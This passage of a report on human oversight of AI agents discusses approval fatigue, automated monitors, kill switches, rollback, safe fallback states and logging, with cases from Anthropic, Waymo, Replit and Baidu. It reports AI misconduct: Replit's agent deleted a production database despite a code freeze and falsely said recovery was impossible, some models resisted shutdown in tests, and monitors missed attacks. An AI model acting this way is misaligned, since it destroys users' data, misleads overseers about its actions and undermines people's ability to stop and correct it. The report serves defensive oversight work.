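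A more cautious classifier would miss fewer overstepping actions but raise more false alarms. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overstepping actions, but it flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 0.4 per cent after the slower second stage. At 1,200 harmless actions an hour, the first stage alone would raise 102 false alarms, and both stages together would raise about five. If each alarm took a person two minutes to review, the 102 false alarms would occupy more than three people full time.

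### What happens when people check machines

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, describes studies of how well people oversee automated decisions. In one, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms while seeing an AI system's suggested classification. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their accuracy fell significantly when they were given wrong recommendations with a limited but easily understood explanation.

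In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made recruitment and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Automation bias alone does not explain this result. Reviewers may notice what a system is doing and accept it because it suits their employer.

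Agreement rates from real use are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. The officers may have been deferring to the system, or it may usually have been right. Telling these apart requires knowing how often officers followed the system when it was wrong.

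Figures on AI agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission; the company's post on building the feature gave 93 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than requests for permission. It doesn't prove that they ignore those requests, because they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

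Anthropic also ran an experiment that avoids this ambiguity. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it had no effect because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

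Combining the two checks would have helped very little, because the testers mostly caught commands that auto mode would have caught anyway. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the two checks had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16.

These results come from a company that sells the product, and none of the testers' own code was at risk. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An engineer responsible for a live database might be more careful or more rushed.

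Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Auto mode was also not yet the default, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

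Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent had either switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command that can do almost anything on the computer. These users may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 to over 40 per cent as users gained experience, while interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. More frequent interruptions are a sign of engagement, but they don't show whether users stepped in before the agent did damage.

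### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests. The requests piled up, and the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

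Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It reported no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual level. Some cars stood still at dark junctions because their software made them wait for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

The cars recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo said these had many causes, including ordinary traffic, and that over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure therefore doesn't measure the backlog of requests, and the filing gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times. None of seven driverless-vehicle companies told a US senator how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*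 (2026).

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

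A firm cannot plan its reviewing staff from the average number of requests, because many can arrive at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be enough when requests are rare and spread out, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars request help at the same time. If 829 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and 70 people each answered one a minute, the last car would wait about 12 minutes. This is only an illustration, since Waymo has not published its staffing or response times for that evening.

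Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's changes fit that view. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

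Waymo has replaced hundreds of decisions about single junctions with one decision about a district. This shortens the queue, but a wrong decision would affect every car in the district at once.

### Helping reviewers do better

Reid and colleagues propose limiting how many requests each reviewer handles, with a separate limit for each level of risk. A firm would monitor how long requests wait, how quickly reviewers approve them and how often reviewers refuse them. When the load exceeds the limit, the firm must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Suppose the firm with 40 agents allows each reviewer 20 requests an hour. Its two reviewers can then handle 40 requests an hour, so the firm must either slow the agents from 1,200 actions an hour to 800 or add a third reviewer. The limit only helps if the agents can pause safely, which Waymo's cars could not.

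An approval screen should show the action and its likely effects before the agent's reasons for it, because those reasons can mislead the reviewer. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't sway it into approving something dangerous. The classifier performed worse when the company included those explanations along with the results of the agent's actions. The clinicians misled by simple explanations had a similar problem. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's.

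A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. In airport-style X-ray screening, software already inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known bad outputs and replays of near misses to the stream of approval requests. The firm must make sure that a planted action cannot run even if a reviewer approves it.

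Small tests give imprecise results. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70 per cent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates compatible with that result. With s as the share caught, n as the number planted and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the range is:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For s = 0.7 and n = 20, this comes to (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or about 48 to 85 per cent. The reviewers may be missing anywhere from about one error in seven to more than half. Narrowing the range to about 63 to 76 per cent would take ten times as many planted errors, with reviewers catching 140 of 200.

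Even a large test measures only how well reviewers catch the errors that someone thought to plant. If those errors are obvious, reviewers will look better than they are. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, which is useful, but the score may then not apply to a team without such tests.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check the notices while working to targets that rewarded volume. A better approval screen would have changed little in either case. A firm that wants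 its reviewers to refuse bad actions has to accept the resulting delays and not punish refusals that turn out to be unnecessary. Some reviewers also need the power to halt an agent after approving its work.

Reid and colleagues also advise having people make some decisions themselves. Someone who only approves an agent's orders may gradually forget how to judge a supplier. Making some choices from scratch preserves that skill and provides examples for evaluating or training the agents. This costs money on every order the agent could have handled, so it makes most sense for work the firm would have to take over if the agents failed.

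Another option is to ask for approval less often and cover more each time. Anthropic lets Claude Code's users review, edit and approve a whole plan before work starts, and they can still intervene later. People appear to read this kind of request more carefully. But a plan can't cover everything that might happen. A user who approves "order pumps from the cheaper distributor" hasn't considered what the agent should do if that distributor offers a different model.

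### Approve first, or supervise from above?

The six agencies, IMDA and Google's Carter favour requiring a person's approval before serious actions. Others think people should usually supervise by setting limits and handling exceptions, while automated monitors check individual actions. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans. The makers of the coding tool Cursor also argue for fewer interruptions. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated approval requests. Both companies sell agents that are more convenient when they ask for approval less often.

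The argument for supervision from above is that forty agents can produce more actions than a small team can read, and a tired person's approval adds little protection. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Automated monitors can also bring in a person when something looks wrong. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

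Supporters of approval can reply that this evidence only counts against asking too often. A person can approve the deletion of a customer database without having to approve every file search. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. Automated monitors also make mistakes. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode initially missed 12 per cent of artificial attacks, and 7 per cent after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

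The strongest objection to sending people fewer requests is that fatigue explains only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so sending fewer requests might leave most of the danger in place. The important actions also have to be picked out, and at 1,200 actions an hour software will usually do this, so a firm that relies on human approval will usually depend on an automated monitor too.

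But supervising from above is also difficult. The EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that firms automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is working. People who rarely need to intervene lose concentration, just as people who constantly click "approve" do. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Supervisors may also have only seconds to understand a situation that the software could not handle.

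Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well people review a small number of important actions when they have time, background knowledge and something at stake. Anthropic's experiment doesn't measure this, because its testers handled a stream of routine requests on code that wasn't their own. Testing a firm's own reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence than either side's general argument.

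For fast, reversible work, the current evidence favours automated checks with people supervising. For actions that are severe and irreversible but can wait, it makes sense to require both an automated check and a person's approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the person would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands. That gain is too small to justify interrupting someone to prevent a £20 mistake, but it could justify a two-minute review before an agent deletes a company's records. Where waiting is dangerous, as at a dark junction, a person has to decide beforehand what the system should do if nobody answers.

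## Can linked systems be stopped and their actions reversed?

Some harmful actions will get past both the permissions and the reviewers. The person in charge then has to stop the system and repair what she can. This involves four separate acts: halting the process, withdrawing its access, stopping the agents it started, and undoing what it did. People often imagine a single "kill switch" that does all four, but if a firm has prepared for only one, the harm may continue after the switch is used.

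### Four acts behind one switch

Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent starts ordering pumps that nobody needs. To work faster, it has launched one helper agent to compare prices and another to arrange transport, and the transport agent has launched a third to reserve loading bays.

| Act | Effect | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the buying agent | It takes no further steps | The helpers keep working, and payments it has scheduled still go out |
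| Withdraw its access | Other systems refuse its new requests | It keeps running, and may carry on in sessions that are already open |
| Stop the agents it started | The helpers take no further steps | Orders already placed still stand |
| Undo what it did | Stock records return to normal and the orders are cancelled | If the agent is still running, it may place the orders again |

Halting an agent is usually quickest, but someone has to know where it is running. Withdrawing its access works even if nobody knows, because the ordering system can refuse the agent's credentials. The withdrawal has to interrupt the agent in the middle of its task, which the corrected spending limit in Reid and colleagues' example failed to do. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so both controls belong in software that the agent cannot alter.

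Stopping the agent suddenly can also do damage. If it is recording the transfer of 200 pumps between two warehouses and stops after subtracting them from the first but before adding them to the second, the pumps disappear from the records. Databases prevent this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A firm can build the agent's tools to do the same.

### Stopping the helpers

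If the buying agent halts first, it can no longer send its helpers a stop signal. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unmonitored and uncontrolled, after someone has terminated their supervising agent. They propose recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop signal to every agent it launched.

The buying agent should first stop launching helpers, then signal its existing helpers to stop. Each helper does the same with its own helpers and confirms that it has stopped. The buying agent halts only after receiving these confirmations. If the loading-bay agent never confirms, the manager knows to check it. A crashed agent cannot send signals, so the firm also needs a register, kept outside the agents, of which agent launched which.

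Automatic expiry covers the helper agents that a stop signal misses. Each agent shuts down at the end of a limited lifespan unless something renews that lifespan. This remedy is slow, since a forgotten agent that takes ten actions a second can still take 6,000 in a ten-minute lifespan. A shorter lifespan would reduce that number but interrupt more legitimate work.

Caps limit how large the problem can become in the meantime. If each new agent launches three others, there are 364 agents after five rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243). A platform that allows only 20 agents at once prevents this, whatever the reason for the growth. Reid and colleagues also recommend ceilings on computing resources and on how often agents call other services. The cumulative spending limits described earlier work similarly.

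A shared cap can halt agents that did not cause the overuse. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a team of agents shares a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent uses the service freely, so the allowance runs out early and every agent's work stalls, including the work of those that made few calls. Giving each agent its own limit, set below the shared one, would keep a single runaway agent from using up the whole allowance.

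### Circuit breakers and false alarms

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or pauses activity when a measured limit is passed. It is useful mainly because people are slow. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second, and a person needs five minutes to notice an alert, understand it and stop the agent:

10 × 300 = 3,000 actions

If the software pauses the agent after 100 actions, the agent stops within ten seconds. The person still needs five minutes to think, but the agent does nothing during that time. If 40 agents misbehave at once and each has its own limit of 100, they can take 4,000 actions in total, so the firm also needs a limit on the combined number.

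The firm must also choose what to count. A breaker that counted every action would pause a normally working agent every ten seconds. Counting actions that are rare in normal work, such as deletions, refunds or payments to new suppliers, makes more sense. Even then, a breaker is little use against a single destructive command. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, reported that an AI agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). No person could have intervened in that time, and if the agent needed only one command, a limit of 100 would not have helped either.

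A more sensitive breaker stops trouble earlier but raises more false alarms. Suppose a firm runs 40 agents around the clock, and its breaker trips wrongly once in every 1,000 hours of an agent's work. The agents work 960 hours a day in total, so the firm gets about one false pause a day, or 350 a year. If each costs £50 in staff time and delayed work, the firm pays £17,500 a year, which is reasonable if it prevents one £100,000 accident a year. But only about one pause in 350 would be real, and an employee who has cleared hundreds of false ones may restart the agent without checking what happened.

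Responding in stages can reduce the disruption caused by stopping a system. Reid and colleagues propose circuit breakers for shared environments that first limit the rate of activity and pause the whole system only if the trouble grows. An agent slowed from ten actions a second to one can take 300 actions in five minutes instead of 3,000, and if the alarm was false, its work has only been delayed. They also recommend hiding the exact trigger from participants, because an agent that knew the limit could stay just below it. However, this also prevents honest participants from planning around the limit.

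Stock markets have used circuit breakers for years, and Reid and colleagues want them wherever many agents trade because of events like the 2010 Flash Crash. However, a pause in trading also stops people from selling when they need to.

### What can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can restore the previous state, compensable if they can't restore it but can make up for the loss, and irreversible if nothing can adequately restore or replace what was lost. If the buying agent changes the stock level at which it reorders pumps, an employee can change it back. If it orders the wrong pumps and the distributor ships them, the manufacturer can return them and pay for shipping, which compensates the distributor but does not recover the time. If a clinic's agent emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer, a later message can't undo the disclosure.

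An action can change category over time. The manufacturer can cancel an order freely until the distributor packs the goods. Deleting a file is reversible as long as a usable copy exists. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season, possibly with the same command that would delete a draft letter.

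Firms can therefore keep more actions reversible, and for longer, by how they arrange the work:

- **Staged changes.** The agent edits a copy, a person or program compares it with the original, and only an accepted copy replaces the live version.
- **Backups and checkpoints.** The system saves its state at intervals so that the firm can return to the last one known to be good. The agent must not be able to delete the saved copies.
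- **Waiting periods.** A transaction stays provisional for a fixed time, during which the principal can cancel it.

A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to check the pending actions. At ten actions a second, 6,000 build up during a ten-minute wait. A person can't read that many, but can cancel the whole queue if an alarm goes off. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents in a deal first issue a structured statement of the terms, which gives each principal something short to review and lets software compare the two versions. The seller must also treat the deal as provisional, because if it ships the goods during the wait, cancelling will involve compensation. When the deal is between different companies, all of these measures depend on an agreement between them.

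Reid and colleagues recommend another kind of delay for markets, between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. The delay gives other participants and regulators time to respond, and weakens the feedback from many agents reacting to one another's latest moves.

Restoring one system does not restore the others linked to it. Suppose the buying agent orders 500 pumps at one o'clock. At two, the manufacturer restores its purchasing database to its noon state because of an unrelated fault. The database no longer shows the order, but the distributor still has it. The agent sees that stock is low and orders another 500. To prevent this, someone has to compare the restored records with everything the firm sent out after noon before restarting the agent.

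### How Replit's deleted database came back

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been using it for nine days when the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. He had already declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. It also says the agent had direct access to the production database during development work and ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no data.

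The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. In a post on 19 July, quoted in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, so accounts differ on how much he had to do himself.

Recovery depended on an earlier copy that had survived the deletion and included the data as well as the program. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes and the agent's conversation history. Neon, which supplies database technology to Replit, describes checkpoints that save code and data together, so that a user can return both to the same moment. Neon is promoting its own product, but saving both makes sense because a program restored without its matching data may not work.

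A button marked "rollback" may not do all this. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. The user must select an option to include the development database, and must restore the production database through a separate procedure. Someone in Lemkin's position who only pressed the rollback button would recover the program but not the customer records.

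Recovery depended on Lemkin trying the rollback even though the agent had told him it was impossible. An agent may generate a statement about what is recoverable without having any information about the storage system's backups, so the storage system's own list of saved versions is better evidence. A firm should also ensure that an employee can start a restore without going through the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". According to Fortune, the company introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it prevents the loss, whereas a restore only limits it. If a shop takes 30 orders an hour and saves its database hourly, it can lose up to 30 orders even if the restore works perfectly.

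### When stopping is the dangerous part

A stopped database is usually harmless for a while, but a stopped physical product may be dangerous because conditions around it keep changing. For example, an electronic lock that loses power can stay locked, which keeps burglars out, or unlock, which lets people escape a fire. Neither setting is safe in every emergency, so the designer has to decide which danger matters more for that door.

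A safe fallback state is the condition a product enters when its normal control fails, and a car, a boiler and an insulin pump each need a very different one.

| | Driverless car | Heating system | Automated insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from stopping | Collision or a blocked road, within seconds | Burst pipes or a cold resident, usually after hours or days in freezing weather | Dangerously high blood sugar, within hours |
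| Danger from carrying on wrongly | Collision | Overheating | Too much insulin, which can be fatal |
| Sensible fallback | Leave the traffic lane and stop where people can get out | Hold a moderate fixed temperature, with a separate cut-out for overheating | Depending on the fault, return to a preset dose or stop and sound an alarm |
| Manual operation | Doors that open from inside, and a way for responders to move the car | A control on the wall | An injection pen, and a patient who knows the dose |
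| Without the cloud | Enough onboard control to reach a safe place | A local thermostat | Dosing and alarms that run on the device |

The right fallback for the pump depends on what has failed. If the glucose sensor fails, a preset dose may be safer than none, but if the pump is delivering too much insulin, it has to stop. A single stop button would trigger the same response in both cases. The boiler, likewise, should shut down at once if it overheats but keep running at a low level if it has only lost its internet connection.

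Several of these fallbacks require the product to work without the cloud, the remote computers that many connected products rely on. The IGF DC IoT guidelines recommend redundancy and edge computing (processing data on or near the device) so that a product keeps working when the cloud is disrupted. For the household in the earlier examples, the heating should still respond to the wall control when the assistant's servers are unreachable, and the resident should be able to open her front door with a key.

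Manual operation also has to remain practical. Reid and colleagues say reviewers need the power to force a system into manual mode. But if nobody at the manufacturer remembers how to order pumps, switching off the buying agent stops all purchasing, so the manager will hesitate to do it. For some products, the manual work is physical. After the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, people had to remove about 60 Waymo cars from the roads by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company.

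A fallback may also be safe only for a limited time. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. Once its battery is flat, a car waiting for instructions can't move when they arrive and has to be towed.

### The night Wuhan's robotaxis stopped

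On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Police said more than 100 had stopped, blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers got out by themselves, but others were afraid to because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

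One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually left through a door that still opened. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, describes worse cases, including a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. It also reports several collisions in which cars hit stopped taxis from behind.

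The commentary attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" strategy that made each car stop where it was. If so, the safety feature endangered passengers by working as designed. This explanation is not an official finding, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April. If the fault was instead in the cars' onboard software, a more reliable connection would not have prevented the stoppage.

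Stopping in place might be tolerable for one car on a quiet street, but a fleet that shares one cloud service can stop all at once. If the operator has ten crews and each needs half an hour to reach a car and move it, the last of 100 stopped cars is not moved for five hours. The operator should plan its recovery for the largest number of cars that one fault can stop, and try to reduce that number, for example by updating the fleet in small groups.

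The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese regulators suspended new licences for driverless vehicles and that Baidu's service in Wuhan closed during the investigation. The licence freeze also affected companies whose cars had kept running. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China had authorised robotaxis again by late July.

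A mandatory national standard may provide a more lasting response. Under the draft described in the Chinese commentary, the car's own system would have to take reasonable control when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Each car would depend less on the cloud, but a person would have less say at the moment of failure. Human control would then lie mostly in the decisions that engineers and regulators made beforehand about where a car may stop.

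### Would these methods work on agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the stop button the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems will work well for AI agents. An automatic kill switch needs a trigger, so somebody has to anticipate and specify the dangerous event, which will often be impossible because agents work in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and there may be none after an agent has taken irreversible actions. They consider it naive to assume, as the Act does, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

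Caps and expiry partly answer the point about triggers. A designer can set a limit of 20 agents or £10,000 a day by knowing how much activity is normal, without predicting why a system might exceed it. A person can also press a stop button because something looks odd, even if nobody listed that oddity beforehand. But these measures work only for failures that involve unusual quantities or develop slowly enough for someone to notice, so they don't catch a single deletion that stays within every limit.

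The point about safe states is harder to answer. Firms can confine agents to actions known to be reversible and require approval for the rest, which is roughly what the Australian Signals Directorate advises. This makes the objection less serious by limiting what agents may do. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight is costly and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work by themselves. A firm may accept having to approve the deletion of customer records but not every email, even though some emails do irreversible harm.

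Lemkin's recovery shows that a restore can work after an agent has acted destructively, even if the agent has said that a restore is impossible. It worked because database engineers had long ago defined what a previous state was. The Wuhan case is better evidence for the objection. Stopping was easy there, but the designers had apparently not defined a safe state for a car in the middle lane of a ring road.

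The law also does not ensure that organisations with a stop button are ready to use it. As Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must design oversight measures, but organisations that use the systems have no clear duty to put those measures into practice. These organisations must, however, monitor the systems and suspend them when certain risks arise. Many agents will not count as high-risk, and the duties for systems that do will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

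An organisation can test its own readiness sooner by stopping its agents at a quiet hour, counting how many are still running a minute later, restoring a backup to a separate machine and checking whether staff can do the work by hand. For a fleet of cars or a hospital ward's pumps, it would have to start with a simulation or a few units that nobody is relying on.

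## How can people find out what linked systems did and test them together?

Before an organisation restarts agents it has stopped, somebody has to work out what they did and what needs fixing. For an agent working alone, reading one log may be enough. When agents hand work to one another, each log records only part of the sequence, and Reid and colleagues say this is why such failures are hard to explain.

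### What a useful record holds

For each action, an investigator needs to know:

- which agent acted, down to the individual copy if several were running
- for whom it acted, noted separately for each task, because an agent that serves a whole office changes principal from one minute to the next
- what input it received and where that input came from
- what authority it had at that moment, such as a spending limit or a person's approval
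- what changed as a result

The result of an agent's action should come from the payment service or database it acted on, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told a user that a rollback was impossible.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of how to trace failures in groups of agents, uses a shorter record of each step's input, output, agent and number. That may be enough to debug a program, but it doesn't show whose money an agent was spending or who had allowed it to.

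Agents' names can confuse investigators. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they repeatedly found the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages and thought it was a stage of a collective project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organisers. The agents had named themselves. If the organisation instead issues the identifiers, and software outside the agents attaches one to every action, investigators don't have to guess which agent a name refers to.

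Records are easier to combine if they share a format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines a common way to record calls to agents in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The format was still changing in 2026. In April, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers calls to the models themselves, had "Development" status. In June, ISO, the international standards body, listed a standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as in its final production steps. According to the German engineering association VDE, a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to the ISO document and should eventually support the AI Act. The draft's topics include how to choose which events to log.

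### One wrong refund, with two kinds of record

Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle refunds. A service agent reads customers' messages, an orders agent works out what the shop owes, and a payment agent sends the money. A customer who bought two lamps at £40 each writes that one arrived broken. The shop owes her £40, but she receives £80.

| Agent | Entry in its own log | What a linked record adds |
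|---|---|---|
| Service agent | 10:02, requested refund for order 5117 | Task 881; the customer's message mentions one broken lamp, but the request to the orders agent gives only the order number |
| Orders agent | 10:02, refund due is £80 | Task 881; the amount comes from the order total |
| Payment agent | 10:03, paid £80 | Task 881; the amount comes from the orders agent, and the agent may pay up to £100 without approval |

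Every entry in the separate logs looks correct. The orders agent may also have handled a dozen requests at 10:02 under its own numbering, so the investigator has to match entries by time and amount. She will probably suspect the orders agent, because the wrong figure first appears in its log.

With a common task number and recorded sources, she can trace the £80 back. The payment agent got the figure from the orders agent, which copied the order total because the request left out that only one lamp was broken. The customer had mentioned this, so the service agent lost the detail when it passed the request on. The investigator can now fix that handoff and search for other tasks in which a complaint about one item led to a refund for the whole order, to find earlier overpayments that no customer reported.

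### When the record does not settle the cause

Nobody can reliably reconnect the events recorded in the separate refund logs. In other cases the record is complete, but the step that caused the failure is still hard to find. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent and the step responsible. Their best automated method identified the agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the step in only 14.2 per cent.

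Newer models do better on the same collection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave its logs to five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs, which averaged 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 per cent of longer ones, which averaged 29. The percentages for the longer logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which the best model found about 11 of the steps and the worst about 7. That difference is too small to rank them. The models named the right agent more often, in 57 to 82 per cent of the longer logs. They are therefore useful for deciding where to start reading, but a firm that changed its system based only on a model's answer would often change the wrong part.

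Reid and colleagues treat missing records and hard-to-find steps as problems that better record-keeping can solve. The results from Zheng and colleagues suggest this is optimistic for hard-to-find steps, because the models struggled to find them even with the whole transcript.

Researchers also define the decisive step differently. Zheng and colleagues define it as the earliest step whose error causes the failure, which in the refund example is the service agent's incomplete request. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. The service agent's omission doesn't meet that definition, because the orders agent could still have asked how many lamps were broken. Failure became inevitable only when the payment agent sent the money. Two careful investigators could therefore read the same complete record and name different agents. The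 shop would benefit from both repairing the handoff and adding a check before payment.

Some harms have no single decisive step. Suppose a £40 lamp arrives a week late, and each agent has its own rule for making amends. The service agent gives the customer £15 as an apology, the orders agent takes £15 off the price because of the delay, and the payment agent adds £15 because the refund was slow. The customer keeps the lamp and receives £45. A complete log would show that every agent followed its rule. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the agents as a group. They recommend assigning responsibility to a role in advance, so that someone (here perhaps the manager in charge of refunds) answers for the combined result even when no single action was wrong.

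### Actions, reasons and written reasoning

A log may show that the orders agent used the order total, but not why. The agent might have lacked the detail about the single lamp, misunderstood the refund policy, or followed an instruction hidden in the customer's message. Each cause needs a different repair.

TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by a technology chief at the networking company Extreme Networks, describes a hypothetical agent that repairs a network fault at 4 a.m. An employee reads the log in the morning and assumes all is well. But the agent also made three other changes, broader than anyone intended, and its constraints didn't require it to flag them. The writer argues that investigators need to know what each agent knew as well as what it did. Extreme Networks sells to the firms that would need such records,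 but the argument doesn't depend on that.

If the record includes the inputs, investigators can test an explanation. They can rerun the orders agent's step by itself, first with the original request and then with the words "one of two lamps" added. They should run each version perhaps twenty times, because a model may respond differently to the same input. If the agent answers £80 nearly every time without those words and £40 nearly every time with them, the missing detail is very probably the cause.

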